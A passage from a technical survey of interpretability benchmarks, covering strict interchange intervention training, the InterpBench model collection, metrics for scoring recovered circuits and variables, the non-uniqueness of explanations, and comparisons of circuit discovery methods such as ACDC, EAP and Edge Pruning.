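3. Change the network's weights so that its output comes closer to the algorithm's.

In the notation used earlier for interchange interventions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

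The swapped activations come from the network's own run on the source input, so the gradient flows back through both runs. The network learns to compute $V$ at the chosen location on the source input and to use whatever value is there on the base input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for logical AND. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden units,

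$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It gives the right answer on all four inputs. The intended alignment is that $h_1$ carries $x_1$ and $h_2$ carries $x_2$.

If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and $h_1$ is swapped in from the source, the algorithm combines a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base and outputs "true". But the network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the IIA is 81.25%.

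Ordinary training can't detect this failure, because no input gives the hidden units the values 0.45 and 0.5 together. A single IIT update raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly shifted the output weights and the threshold. All 32 swaps then gave the right answer.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse doesn't hold, since the updated AND network has an IIA of 100% but a loss above zero. This is possible because the loss depends on the exact output scores, while IIA depends only on the final answers.

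IIT was originally developed to improve models, and was only later used to make test cases for interpretability. One of the original tasks shows the network four handwritten digits in a square, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. On this task and two language tasks, IIT beat both data augmentation and multi-task training. Multi-task training resembles probing, except that it also changes the network's own weights to make a variable readable. As with probing, the network may never use that information, whereas IIT requires the information to affect the output.

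### Stopping the other components from helping

IIT swaps activity only in components that the alignment assigns to a variable. It leaves the others unconstrained, a gap that matters for testing. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes $3x + 2$ and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit.

Suppose that in such a network the circuit node computes $3x + 2$, a second node adds $x$ to the output, and a third subtracts $x$. For $x = 1$ the output is 5, and if we swap in the circuit node's value from $x = 4$, it becomes 14. Both outputs are right, and the network passes every test that IIT applies. But if we swap only the second node's value from $x = 4$, the output rises from 5 to 8, although this node is supposed to have no effect on the output. A discovery method that reported the second node would be wrong according to the label, even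 though it described the network correctly.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, and call the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It swaps a component $U$ that the alignment assigns to no variable, and requires the output to stay at $y_b$, the correct answer for the base:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

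In the example, the loss compares 8 with 5 and pushes the second node to stop responding to $x$. SIIT also includes an ordinary behaviour loss, which compares the network's output with the correct answer when nothing is swapped.

The strictness loss still lets an unused component contribute a constant. If a node adds 0.3 to the output on every input, replacing its value with the one from another input doesn't change the output. The loss also covers only the inputs in the task, so an unused component may respond to other inputs.

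### Building InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Eighty-five of them follow Tracr circuits. The programs for 59 of these circuits come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench, and Gupta and colleagues generated the other 26 with GPT-4. The remaining model follows a simplified version of the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

For each Tracr circuit, the compiled transformer is the high-level model, and its attention heads and MLPs are the variables. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually has one or two, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. Each head has half the internal dimension of a Tracr head. Training assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in its own layer.

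Using whole components as variables limits what the tester knows. In a sorting network trained by this procedure, the two components that jointly produce `target_pos` would be two separate variables. A tester who wants to group components by line of the RASP program has to work out the groups from the program.

The tester also doesn't know how a component encodes its result, as was the case with compression. SIIT constrains only the effects of swapping a component's whole output, so a trained MLP could hold a position as a one-hot code, as a number, or in some other way. SIIT also doesn't constrain the parts of an attention head, so a trained head may receive the relevant information through the weights that determine where it attends, the weights that determine what it copies, or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore score circuit discovery methods on whole heads, and they suggest training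 future models with smaller units, such as subspaces.

The 16 main Tracr-derived models were each trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs. Training continued until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on held-out data. Strict IIA is the share of swaps in unused components that leave the output unchanged. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

When Gupta and colleagues gave the strictness loss too little weight during training, test scores fell by up to 20%. The results also varied a lot with the random starting point for some programs and hardly at all for others.

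For the name task, InterpBench reduces the 26 heads found by Wang and colleagues to three steps. The first finds the earlier position of a repeated token, the second copies the token from there, and the third raises the scores of all names except that one. The network has six layers with four heads each, and training assigns each step to an entire layer. Several heads may therefore share one variable, which is unusual among InterpBench's models. The label gives the correct group of heads but doesn't determine how they divide the computation.

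### Checking that the circuits are real

To test whether the labels were right, Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of each node (each head or MLP). They swapped in the node's activity from another input and counted how often the output stopped being correct. For numerical outputs, a difference of at least 0.05 counted as a change. A node outside the circuit should have an effect close to zero.

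Plain IIT failed this test. Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the same setup but no strictness loss, and nodes outside the circuit often had large effects. In the SIIT networks, almost all such nodes had no measurable effect. The node with the largest effect, in the `frac_prevs` network, changed 9% of outputs, even though that network had the highest strictness weight.

Most nodes inside the circuits changed nearly every output, but there were exceptions. In the network for the identity program, which returns its input, at least one circuit node had no measurable effect on the output for these inputs. The circuit labels come from the compiled program, so a method that left out such a node would still lose points.

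A second measure compares a swap's effect on the whole distribution of output probabilities with the effect of replacing the entire input. SIIT also separated the two kinds of node clearly on this measure, and IIT again did not.

SIIT trains with swaps, so a test that also uses swaps favors the networks it produces. Gupta and colleagues also tested the networks with ablation, which replaces a node's activity with a fixed value, either its average over the dataset (mean ablation) or zero (zero ablation). For five of the networks, the table gives the largest effect of any node outside the circuit, measured as the share of outputs changed. The last column gives the accuracy after mean ablation of all outside nodes together.

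| Program | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy, all outside nodes at their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| `pair_balance` | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Count words by length | 0% | 0% | 11% | 97% |
| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 89% |
| Reverse words, with exceptions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |

The labels for which nodes belong to the circuit are consistent with the effects of mean-ablating single nodes. But zero-ablating some nodes outside the circuit has large effects. In the network for the bracket program `pair_balance`, zero-ablating at least one such node changed every output.

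Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that the result may come from zero ablation, which is widely considered unreliable. The constants that SIIT permits can explain at least part of the result. If an unused head always adds 0.3 and the rest of the network has learned to rely on it, a swap or a mean ablation leaves the 0.3 in place, while zero ablation removes it and shifts a numerical output by more than the tolerance. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues also found that most nodes outside the circuit that have a large zero-ablation effect have activity that is small and varies little. A few don't fit, including the last MLP in the word-counting network, whose role they say they don't yet understand.

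It seems reasonable to leave a node whose output is constant out of the circuit, because a constant isn't a step of the algorithm. But a discovery method that uses zero ablation will find these nodes, and the benchmark will count them as mistakes.

More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that the labelled circuit for `frac_prevs` fails on every input when everything else is ablated. Many researchers judge proposed circuits by this test. Gupta and colleagues respond that numerical tasks are sensitive to small shifts, and that ablating many nodes at once pushes any model into unfamiliar states. They also report that accuracy on `frac_prevs` rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 99% with a tolerance of 0.5. However, the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would score 100% with the larger tolerance.

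The labels therefore seem sound for methods that test components one at a time with swaps or averages, but they are less reliable for methods that remove everything outside a proposed circuit, especially on numerical tasks.

### Changes to the training

One possible cause of this weakness is that SIIT originally swapped only one unused component at a time. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) suspected that networks could learn to compensate for these single swaps. For example, if two unused heads both copy the work of a circuit head, training disturbs only one of them at a time, and a later MLP might learn to ignore whichever head disagrees with the input. To prevent this, they include each unused node in the swap with a probability of 50%, so training sometimes disturbs all of them at once.

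Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed how the losses are combined. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update on the sum worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso saw the same problem with the sum, but it troubled them that separate updates minimised three different losses in turn. They traced the problem with the sum to the optimiser, which keeps a running memory of past gradients. Training on the sum succeeded when they shortened that memory.

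Gupta and colleagues used the summed loss and the random sampling for the 69 models they added after their main evaluation. Many of these score slightly below 100% on at least one of the two accuracies. For example, a network that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92% IIA and 99.62% strict IIA. A version of `frac_prevs` for longer sequences reached 100% and 99.98%.

### Several circuits in one model

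Each InterpBench model performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. InterpBench models also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activity into many rarely active features.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fill this gap by training several known circuits into one transformer. They designed four small algorithms by hand, two of them about parentheses, and divided each into steps that a single attention head or MLP can perform. They first trained each algorithm into its own network to check that a transformer could carry it out as specified. They then wrote a combined high-level model that performs several of the tasks, and used SIIT to train all the circuits into one network. The circuits share an MLP but use separate attention heads.

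Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that neurons in the shared MLP would become polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, as many neurons in trained models do. They could have forced this by assigning different variables to the same neurons, but they wanted it to arise through training. They ran out of time to check whether it did.

Even without that check, these models pose a grouping problem that the single-task models don't. The shared MLP belongs to several circuits, so a method that puts each component into exactly one group can't give the right answer. A correct grouping must either allow overlapping groups or split the MLP into smaller parts, and SIIT applied to whole components doesn't determine what those parts are.

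### How often the training succeeds

A later attempt to extend InterpBench produced usable models from only 8 of 30 candidate programs, although the number of models in the original collection suggests that SIIT works on most programs. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed more labelled circuits to train a network that predicts circuits in unseen models. They tried to compile the 30 programs, which came from TracrBench, and applied InterpBench's training procedure. They then reloaded each trained transformer from its saved weights and checked whether it behaved like the source program on held-out inputs. Twenty-one transformers failed this check, and one program did not compile within the time limit.

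InterpBench already included 59 TracrBench programs, so the candidates may have been harder than average. In any case, this kind of filtering favours programs that gradient descent can easily fit to a prescribed circuit, so a discovery method may score higher on the models that pass than it would on a random sample of programs.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 InterpBench models because their circuits were identical to those of 8 others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the TracrBench programs apply one function, such as the sine, cube or factorial, to each number separately. These programs don't need to move information between positions, so they can easily end up with the same circuit, and a method that finds the circuit for one will probably find it for the rest.

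SIIT also leaves one of Tracr's simplifications in place: as Tan and colleagues note, the Tracr-derived models still have no normalisation layers.

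## What counts as recovering the true variables?

Methods tested on the compiled sorting network can return different kinds of answers: a ranking of connections, a division of the layers into groups, a set of numbers that should track the program's variables, or a whole program. Each kind needs a different score, and a high or low score can mislead in different ways depending on the kind of answer.

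### Connections

Circuit discovery methods usually rank the connections (edges) between components, or have a setting that controls how many edges they keep. Gupta and colleagues vary this setting and compute the edge AUROC. Let $T$ be the set of edges in the true circuit, $F$ the set of all other edges, and $s_e$ the importance the method assigns to edge $e$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{f \in F} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_t > s_f] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s_f] \Big).$$

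AUROC counts every edge equally and doesn't measure whether the selected edges work together. In the sorting network, for example, the input, the output and the four layers can be treated as nodes with 15 possible forward edges between them. The program needs five of these edges: input to attention 1, attention 1 to MLP 1, MLP 1 to attention 2, input to attention 2, and attention 2 to output. Suppose a method ranks four of them at the top and the edge from the input to attention 2 at the very bottom. It ranks the needed edge higher in 40 of the 50 comparisons between a needed and an unneeded edge, so its AUROC is 0.8. But the edge it ranks last brings the numbers to the layer that moves them, so a circuit without that edge can't sort them.

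AUROC is also a poor guide to how many false edges a user will get. With 10 true edges among 1,000, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a true edge ranks below about 50 false ones on average.

Scoring edges is still much stricter than scoring components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing a discovered circuit in Pythia models. One keeps only the edges the method selected, while the other keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them was selected. The second way raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

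### Groups

To compare two groupings, we can go through all pairs of parts and check whether each grouping puts the pair together or apart. Let $p$ be the number of pairs, $t$ the number that the true grouping puts together, $g$ the number that the guess puts together, and $b$ the number that both do. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree:

$$\text{Rand} = \frac{p - t - g + 2b}{p}.$$

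Two groupings agree on many pairs by luck. If we shuffled the parts at random but kept the group sizes, $b$ would be $tg/p$ on average. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this and rescales:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{b - tg/p}{\tfrac{1}{2}(t+g) - tg/p}.$$

A perfect match scores 1, a random guess scores 0 on average, and a guess can score below 0.

The sorting network has four layers: attention 1 (A1), MLP 1 (M1), attention 2 (A2) and MLP 2 (M2), which is idle. That makes six pairs, and the true grouping puts only A1 and M1 together.

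| Grouping | Rand | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|
| {A1, M1}, {A2}, {M2} (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {A1}, {M1, A2}, {M2} | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| {A1, A2}, {M1}, {M2} | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| {A1, M1, A2}, {M2} | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| {A1, M1, M2}, {A2} | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four layers together | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| All four layers separate | 0.83 | 0.00 |

For the second row, $t = g = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the adjusted index is $(0 - 1/6)/(1 - 1/6) = -0.2$. There are six ways to pair two of the four layers and leave the other two ungrouped. The correct one scores 1 and the other five score −0.2, so the average is 0.

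The plain Rand index is the worse of the two here, because a method that groups nothing scores higher on it than every other wrong guess in the table. But the adjusted index is also sensitive to how the tester treats idle parts. Suppose the network had 16 more idle layers and the tester put all 17 into one group. If the second-row guess grouped them the same way, it would score 0.97 instead of −0.2, because it would get all 136 idle pairs right. It is safer to score the selection of working parts first, and then the grouping of those parts alone.

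The index has two other limitations. It requires every part to be in exactly one group, so it can't score the overlapping groups needed to describe a shared MLP. It also counts pairs, so a group of ten parts contributes 45 pairs while a group of two contributes one. A method can therefore miss several small variables with little effect on its score.

### Which of these groupings are wrong?

The grouping {A1, A2}, {M1}, {M2} is wrong because MLP 1 uses the output of attention 1, and attention 2 uses the output of MLP 1, so the first two groups would depend on each other. The grouping {A1, M1, M2}, {A2} is also wrong because it includes an idle layer in the group that produces the count.

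The grouping {A1, M1, A2}, {M2} gets the same 0.33, although nothing in it is false. The three layers together sort a list. The description is coarser than the program, but it only omits `target_pos`.

The formal definition of causal abstraction allows this. As Saulus and colleagues state it, an abstraction needs a state map $\tau$, which computes the high-level variables from the network's activity, and an intervention map $\omega$, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. For every intervention $i$ that the abstraction covers, intervening on the network and then applying $\tau$ must give the same result as applying $\omega(i)$ to the high-level model. The merged description meets this condition for any intervention that replaces the sorted list, but it has no counterpart for an intervention that replaces the counts, so we can use it to answer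 fewer questions about the network.

The second row is harder to judge. The guess {A1}, {M1, A2}, {M2} is wrong about which layers produce `target_pos`, because the count appears only after MLP 1. But attention 1 already outputs $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the count, and MLP 1 only converts that to $w$. Take the base list 4, 2, 7 and the source list 2, 4, 7, whose counts are 0, 1 and 2. With the source's counts, the program leaves the base list in its original order. Swapping in the source's output at attention 1 gives the same result as swapping it in at MLP 1, so interchange interventions can't show that one boundary is right and the other wrong. To mark this guess as an error, a tester has to specify beforehand that groups should match the lines of the program.

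The two extreme groupings show why a tester has to specify a level of detail. Putting everything in one group describes the network as a single step from input to output, while giving every part its own group only repeats the network's layout. Both descriptions are accurate for every network that computes the right function, so a method could be accurate every time without discovering anything. Both groupings score 0 on the adjusted index, so such a method gets no credit. But a method that correctly separated $1/(1+w)$ from the count would also score 0 here, since it would return four separate layers.

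For compiled models, the compiler's merged graph sets this level. If a method sets its own level, the tester can check whether one grouping nests inside the other. A guess is finer than the reference if every guessed group lies inside a true group, and coarser if every true group lies inside a guessed group. The tester still has to check the idle parts separately, because {A1, M1, M2}, {A2} also passes the nesting test as coarser.

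### Variables

When a method returns variables, the tester can record their values on many inputs and compare them with the true ones. For $m$ true variables $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and $m$ recovered variables $\hat{z}_1, \dots, \hat{z}_m$, the mean correlation coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big|\text{corr}(z_k, \hat{z}_{\pi(k)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The matching makes the order of the variables irrelevant, and the absolute correlation ignores sign, scale and offset. A method that numbers positions from 1 instead of 0, or counts them backwards, loses nothing.

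This tolerance is justified but doesn't go far enough. Saulus and colleagues prove, for the class of models they study, that if we replace any high-level variable with a one-to-one function of itself and adjust the steps that produce and use it, the low-level system behaves the same, with or without interventions. No experiment can therefore favour one labelling over another. They also point out that, without further assumptions, we could split one variable into two with no observable effect.

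However, absolute correlation is unaffected only by linear changes to a variable. The quantity $1/(1+w)$ determines the count exactly, yet its absolute correlation with the count is 0.96 on lists of three distinct numbers and 0.81 on lists of ten. On the list 4, 2, 7, the numbers themselves correlate with their counts at 0.99, so the wrong variable (size) scores higher than the right one encoded as $1/(1+w)$. Testing on more lists corrects this ranking, since the correlation for size falls to about 0.7 over many lists of three numbers drawn at random from a wide range.

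When Saulus and colleagues expect nonlinear recodings, they replace ordinary correlation with the randomized dependence coefficient, which also detects curved relationships. They argue that a score that ignores only linear recodings makes sense only if the tester is willing to assume linear mechanisms.

Intermediate scores are easy to overrate. If a method returns the sum and the difference of two unrelated variables with equal variance, each output correlates at 0.71 with each original, so the method scores 0.71 without separating the variables. Saulus and colleagues measured a similar baseline by randomly rotating either the true variables or the recovered ones, which mixes them together. The scores were between 0.58 and 0.70, so a score of 0.7 is close to what a method can get without separating the variables.

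Like the probes that Geiger and colleagues criticised, a high correlation also doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

### Whole programs

Some methods return a complete program, which the tester can run. The simplest score for a recovered program $\hat{P}$ is the share of test inputs $X$ on which it agrees with the true program $P$:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{P}(x) = P(x)\big].$$

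A perfect score means only that the two programs compute the same function on those inputs. For example, a program that sorts by counting tokens gives the same output as `sort_unique` on every list of distinct numbers but never computes `target_pos`. The one-layer networks of Weiss and colleagues apparently sorted this way.

To check whether a recovered program is the planted one, a tester has to compare their intermediate variables as well as their outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain with exactly the same output probabilities for every input, and proves that no number of trials limited to inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit separates them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

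### Is the planted algorithm the only correct answer?

All these scores use the planted algorithm as the correct answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria for an explanation identify a single answer. They used networks small enough to test every candidate. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

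Starting from the network, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each formula.

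Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on many networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

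Many of these explanations describe the same algorithm with different labels, though, as the listings for another XOR network show. In that network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the intervention test. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs true when both results are true. Another computes "neither" and "both", and outputs true when both results are false. These two formulas assign their results to the same neurons and differ only in which value they call true. The other two formulas differ from each other in the same way, so the four formulas describe two algorithms.

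Some of the gate readings also differ only in cases that never arise when the network runs normally. In one circuit, two readings differ on what the output neuron does when both neurons feeding it are at 0, a combination that no input produces. An interchange intervention can produce it, and the network's output would then rule out one of the readings. The first search never intervenes, so its very large counts are partly due to a weak criterion.

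The second search does intervene, but its results are still ambiguous. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons can carry "A or B", and both choices pass every swap. In their basic set-up, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 algorithms per network and 2.8 mappings per algorithm, far fewer than 45,500 but still more than one.

### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network's behaviour, any explanation that does this reliably will serve, and finding a second one doesn't make the first less useful. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics in this way, although the two posit different underlying entities. This argument is weaker for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular mechanism is present, because two explanations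 that predict equally well can differ on whether it is.

An auditor may still be able to make a weaker claim, such as "some set of at most $k$ components is enough to carry this variable", which several sets can satisfy at once. He et al. used interventions to certify 220 of 223 such claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

Another option is to prefer the smallest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not narrow the candidates to one in their networks. The approach worked better for He and colleagues, who studied five models with GPT-2's architecture that differ only in their random seed. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough to carry the answer to the name task. But at a stricter threshold some models needed three heads, so the smallest circuit depends on the threshold the researcher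 picks.

Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and they concede that larger models may behave differently. One of their results gives some reason to expect this, since the number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. Even so, there is some evidence of alternative explanations in pretrained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons that could shift the answer to the intermediate step, then tested all 4,096 subsets of them. When all 12 neurons together shifted the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 questions for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. Such pairs were more common when the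 model was less sure of its answer, perhaps because an uncertain answer is easier to change. Changing an answer is also a much weaker requirement than carrying a variable through every swap.

Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can be samples of a single mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests separated them. If they are right, scoring circuits by edge AUROC would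 count some equally good circuits as wrong. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a functional measurement in which alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so this doesn't hold everywhere.

### What planting an algorithm settles

As long as every matched swap succeeds, a method that returns the planted algorithm and alignment has given a right answer.

Strict training also rules out some of the rival explanations. In the XOR network, a second neuron could carry "A or B" because nothing in the training stopped it. When SIIT succeeds, it stops unused components from carrying the algorithm's variables on the task's inputs. This is close to Méloux and colleagues' recommendation that an explanation give a causal justification for every component it leaves out.

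Planting an algorithm in a transformer doesn't rule out competing explanations within the planted components. A competing explanation may use a different encoding, draw a boundary one layer earlier, or follow another algorithm whose variables fit in the same places. When a method returns an answer other than the planted one, the tester should run the matched swaps for the method's own algorithm and alignment before marking the answer wrong. The answer is an error if the swaps fail, but if they succeed, it may be a relabelling, a coarser or finer description, or a competing explanation.

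A feature that passes the swap test may also be an artefact. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". It imagines adding one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. An alignment method can still choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping along this halfway direction changes the verb when base and source differ in gender, as if the model chose between "is" and "are" by gender. With a suitable alignment, such a feature can pass the swap test, but a tester who built the network knows that the neuron has no outgoing weights and can reject the answer.

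## Do circuit discovery methods find the components the algorithm uses?

Circuit discovery methods are meant to pick out the connections that a behaviour depends on. Any grouping starts from this selection, so later steps can't repair a mistake in it. If a method drops MLP layer 1 from the compiled sorting network, no grouping of the remaining layers can contain the group that produces `target_pos`. If it keeps the idle MLP layer 2, that layer has to be put in a group even though it belongs in none.

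### How the methods choose connections

Circuit discovery methods treat a transformer as a graph. An edge from one component to another represents the part of the second component's input that the first one wrote. To remove an edge, researchers usually replace its value with the value it would have on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Other components still receive the original value, so this is an interchange intervention on a single connection. A good circuit is a small set of edges that keeps the output close to the full model's when all other edges are corrupted.

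**ACDC** (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests edges one at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it corrupts one incoming edge and measures how much this increases the difference between the output and the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge permanently and continues with the pruned model. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests. If two edges carry the same information and either one is enough, ACDC drops the one it tests first and keeps the other. It is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge.

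**Subnetwork probing** (SP) learns a mask for each component, a number between 0 and 1 that blends the component's original activity with its corrupted activity. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's with as few components as possible. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. An edge-level version learns a mask for each edge instead.

**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from the gradient. Let $m_e$ be what edge $e$ carries on the original input, $\tilde{m}_e$ what it carries on the corrupted input, and $L$ the loss. Then

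$$\text{score}(e) = (\tilde{m}_e - m_e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_e},$$

which is the size of the change multiplied by the slope at the original input. This takes a fixed number of passes through the model, however many edges there are. But it assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, and it ignores how the effect of one edge depends on the others.

**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the original and the corrupted values. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and corrupting an edge moves $x$ from 10 to −10, so the probability falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The slope at $x = 10$ is only 0.000045, so EAP predicts a fall of 0.0009. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points gives a predicted fall of 0.998, which is nearly correct.

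**Edge Pruning** also learns a mask for each edge, so it is a close relative of edge-level SP. As Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, set it up, component $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the original and corrupted outputs of an earlier component $j$, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask. Each component now reads a different mixture, so the method has to store every earlier output separately instead of adding them all into one residual stream. Training gradually raises the share of edges that the method should remove. Edge masks alone had trouble reaching very sparse circuits, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component, which can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

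### The first tests on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models. One runs the `frac_prevs` program, which gives the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when they replaced removed edges with corrupted activations, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when they used zeros instead.

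The programs may explain why the replacement matters so much. The head that computes `frac_prevs` reads `is_x` from MLP layer 1, but it also needs the positions from the input to tell which tokens came earlier. Positions are the same on every input, so swapping them in from another input changes nothing, and ACDC removes an edge that the program uses. The problem is worse for reversal, where one head computes the length of the list. If the original and corrupted lists are equally long, swapping its output cannot show that the head does anything.

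Replacing the positions with zeros does disrupt the attention pattern, so zero ablation finds these edges. It also handles idle components correctly in compiled models, where they write exact zeros and zeroing them has no effect. But in InterpBench's networks, idle components may write constants, and zeroing those can change the output. Zero ablation is therefore the least trustworthy ablation on more realistic models, even though it worked perfectly on Tracr models.

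Bhaskar and colleagues later ran Edge Pruning on the same two programs, and it recovered both circuits perfectly. If they replaced the removed edges with corrupted activations, as they normally do, Edge Pruning succeeded where ACDC had done poorly. If they used zeros, it only matched ACDC.

Two small programs aren't enough to rank methods reliably. Conmy and colleagues took their other three circuits from language models, using circuits found by people as the reference. They warn that such references probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Bhaskar and colleagues later left SP out of their comparison because they took these results to show that it was much worse than ACDC, while Gupta and colleagues took the same results to show that the two were about equally good.

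Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on a network whose trained weights they had reset, so that there was no circuit to find. SP could still optimise its objective to some extent, especially with zero ablation, and so could a simpler method that ranks components by importance. This suggests that both are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Five methods on InterpBench

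With InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues could compare methods on many more known circuits. They ran ACDC, both versions of SP, EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main Tracr-derived models and computed the edge AUROC for each method on each model. ACDC came out ahead of the others, though not always by much:

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node-level SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
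| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.54 | 0.028 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model beats the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues count anything above 0.71 as large. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

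In the last two rows, the smaller effect has the lower p-value, which a paired test could explain. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but their p-values fit a paired one, which compares two methods on the same model. For example, their p-value for edge-level SP against plain EAP is 0.000031, or $2/2^{16}$, which is what a paired test gives when one method wins on all 16 models. If the test was paired, ACDC beat edge-level SP fairly consistently, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between models.

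Gupta and colleagues conclude from the third row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. But the test, run on 16 models, only failed to find a significant difference (p = 0.099), which doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good.

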